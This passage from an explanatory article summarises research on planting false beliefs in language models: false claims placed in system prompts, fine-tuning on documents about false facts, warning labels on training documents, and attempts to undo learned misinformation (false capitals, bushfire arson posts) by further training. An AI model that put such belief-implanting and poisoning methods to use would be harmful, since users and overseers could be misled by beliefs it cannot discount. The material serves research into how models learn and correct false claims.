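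So a statement corrected in the prompt still has some influence on the model, and a challenge in the prompt seems to have even less effect on a claim learned in training. The comparison is uneven, however, because the prompted model could still fall back on its original knowledge of baking temperatures, while the other model had been trained against that knowledge. The challenge also didn't specify which claim was false, so a specific correction might work better.

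The difference may arise because models keep track of where a prompted claim came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false claims in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B under the label "facts". They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the claim without citing the prompt as its source anywhere, including in the written reasoning. The ordinary model met this standard on 9 percent of simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim came from. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" also appeared in its internal activations.

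The researchers then trained the model on documents about 10,000 false claims, with each document's claim in the prompt. The rate rose to 86 percent for new claims, and the researchers found little sign in the activations that the model treated them as false. An ordinary model can therefore stop relying on a claim in its prompt by discounting the prompt, but it may have no source to discount if it learned the claim in training.

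### Training documents marked as false

A developer could leave a false document in the training data and add a warning, similar to Gracia's labels in the prompt. In informal fine-tuning tests posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that the warning "The document below is false" had little effect, and models still learned to treat the claims as true. They did so significantly less when the document was attributed to a known fiction author or came with a credible expert's denial.

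This is weak evidence from one person's experiments, but the training loss suggests how it could happen. The model learns to predict the false text after the warning, and the loss doesn't require it to treat the claim as doubtful when someone later asks about it without the warning. A fiction author's name may work better because the training data contains many invented stories, and the model can learn the document as one more of them.

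### Correcting a model by further training

Training can also supply the correction afterwards. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation without triggers*, trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then tested them both with direct questions and with a game:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
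3. Each city has its own pattern of right answers, and a fixed rule picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers.

In one experiment, researchers replaced true statements about capitals with false ones in a model's training data, and later trained the model on the true capitals. Afterward, the model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but in the game it picked the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the chance rate of 12.5 percent. Models that had never learned the false capitals picked the right city 88.4 percent of the time after the same extra training.

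These errors suggest that the model had mostly lost the ability to answer this type of question, not that the withdrawn claim still shaped its decisions. Only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital, and the model said "true" about half the time whether or not that was the right answer. Accuracy after the correction was much higher, at 82.7 percent, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them.

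Leaving the false statements out of later training doesn't undo their effect. After 2,048 more training steps that didn't mention the countries concerned, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real Facebook posts that blamed arsonists for the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed more than 180 arrests for arson, but police had taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 for models trained on corrected versions and 1 for those trained on neutral text. The corrected versions replaced the false posts, so this comparison shows the benefit of editing the data before training, not of adding a correction later.

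The researchers varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to find out which mattered. When the posts gave the correct number, 24, but used the words "arrests for arson", the models still asserted arson arrests in 58.3 percent of answers. When the posts gave the wrong number, 183, but described the charges accurately, the models never asserted arson arrests, though they repeated the wrong number in 41.7 percent of answers. Correcting only the number in the training data would therefore have left the false story about arrests largely intact.
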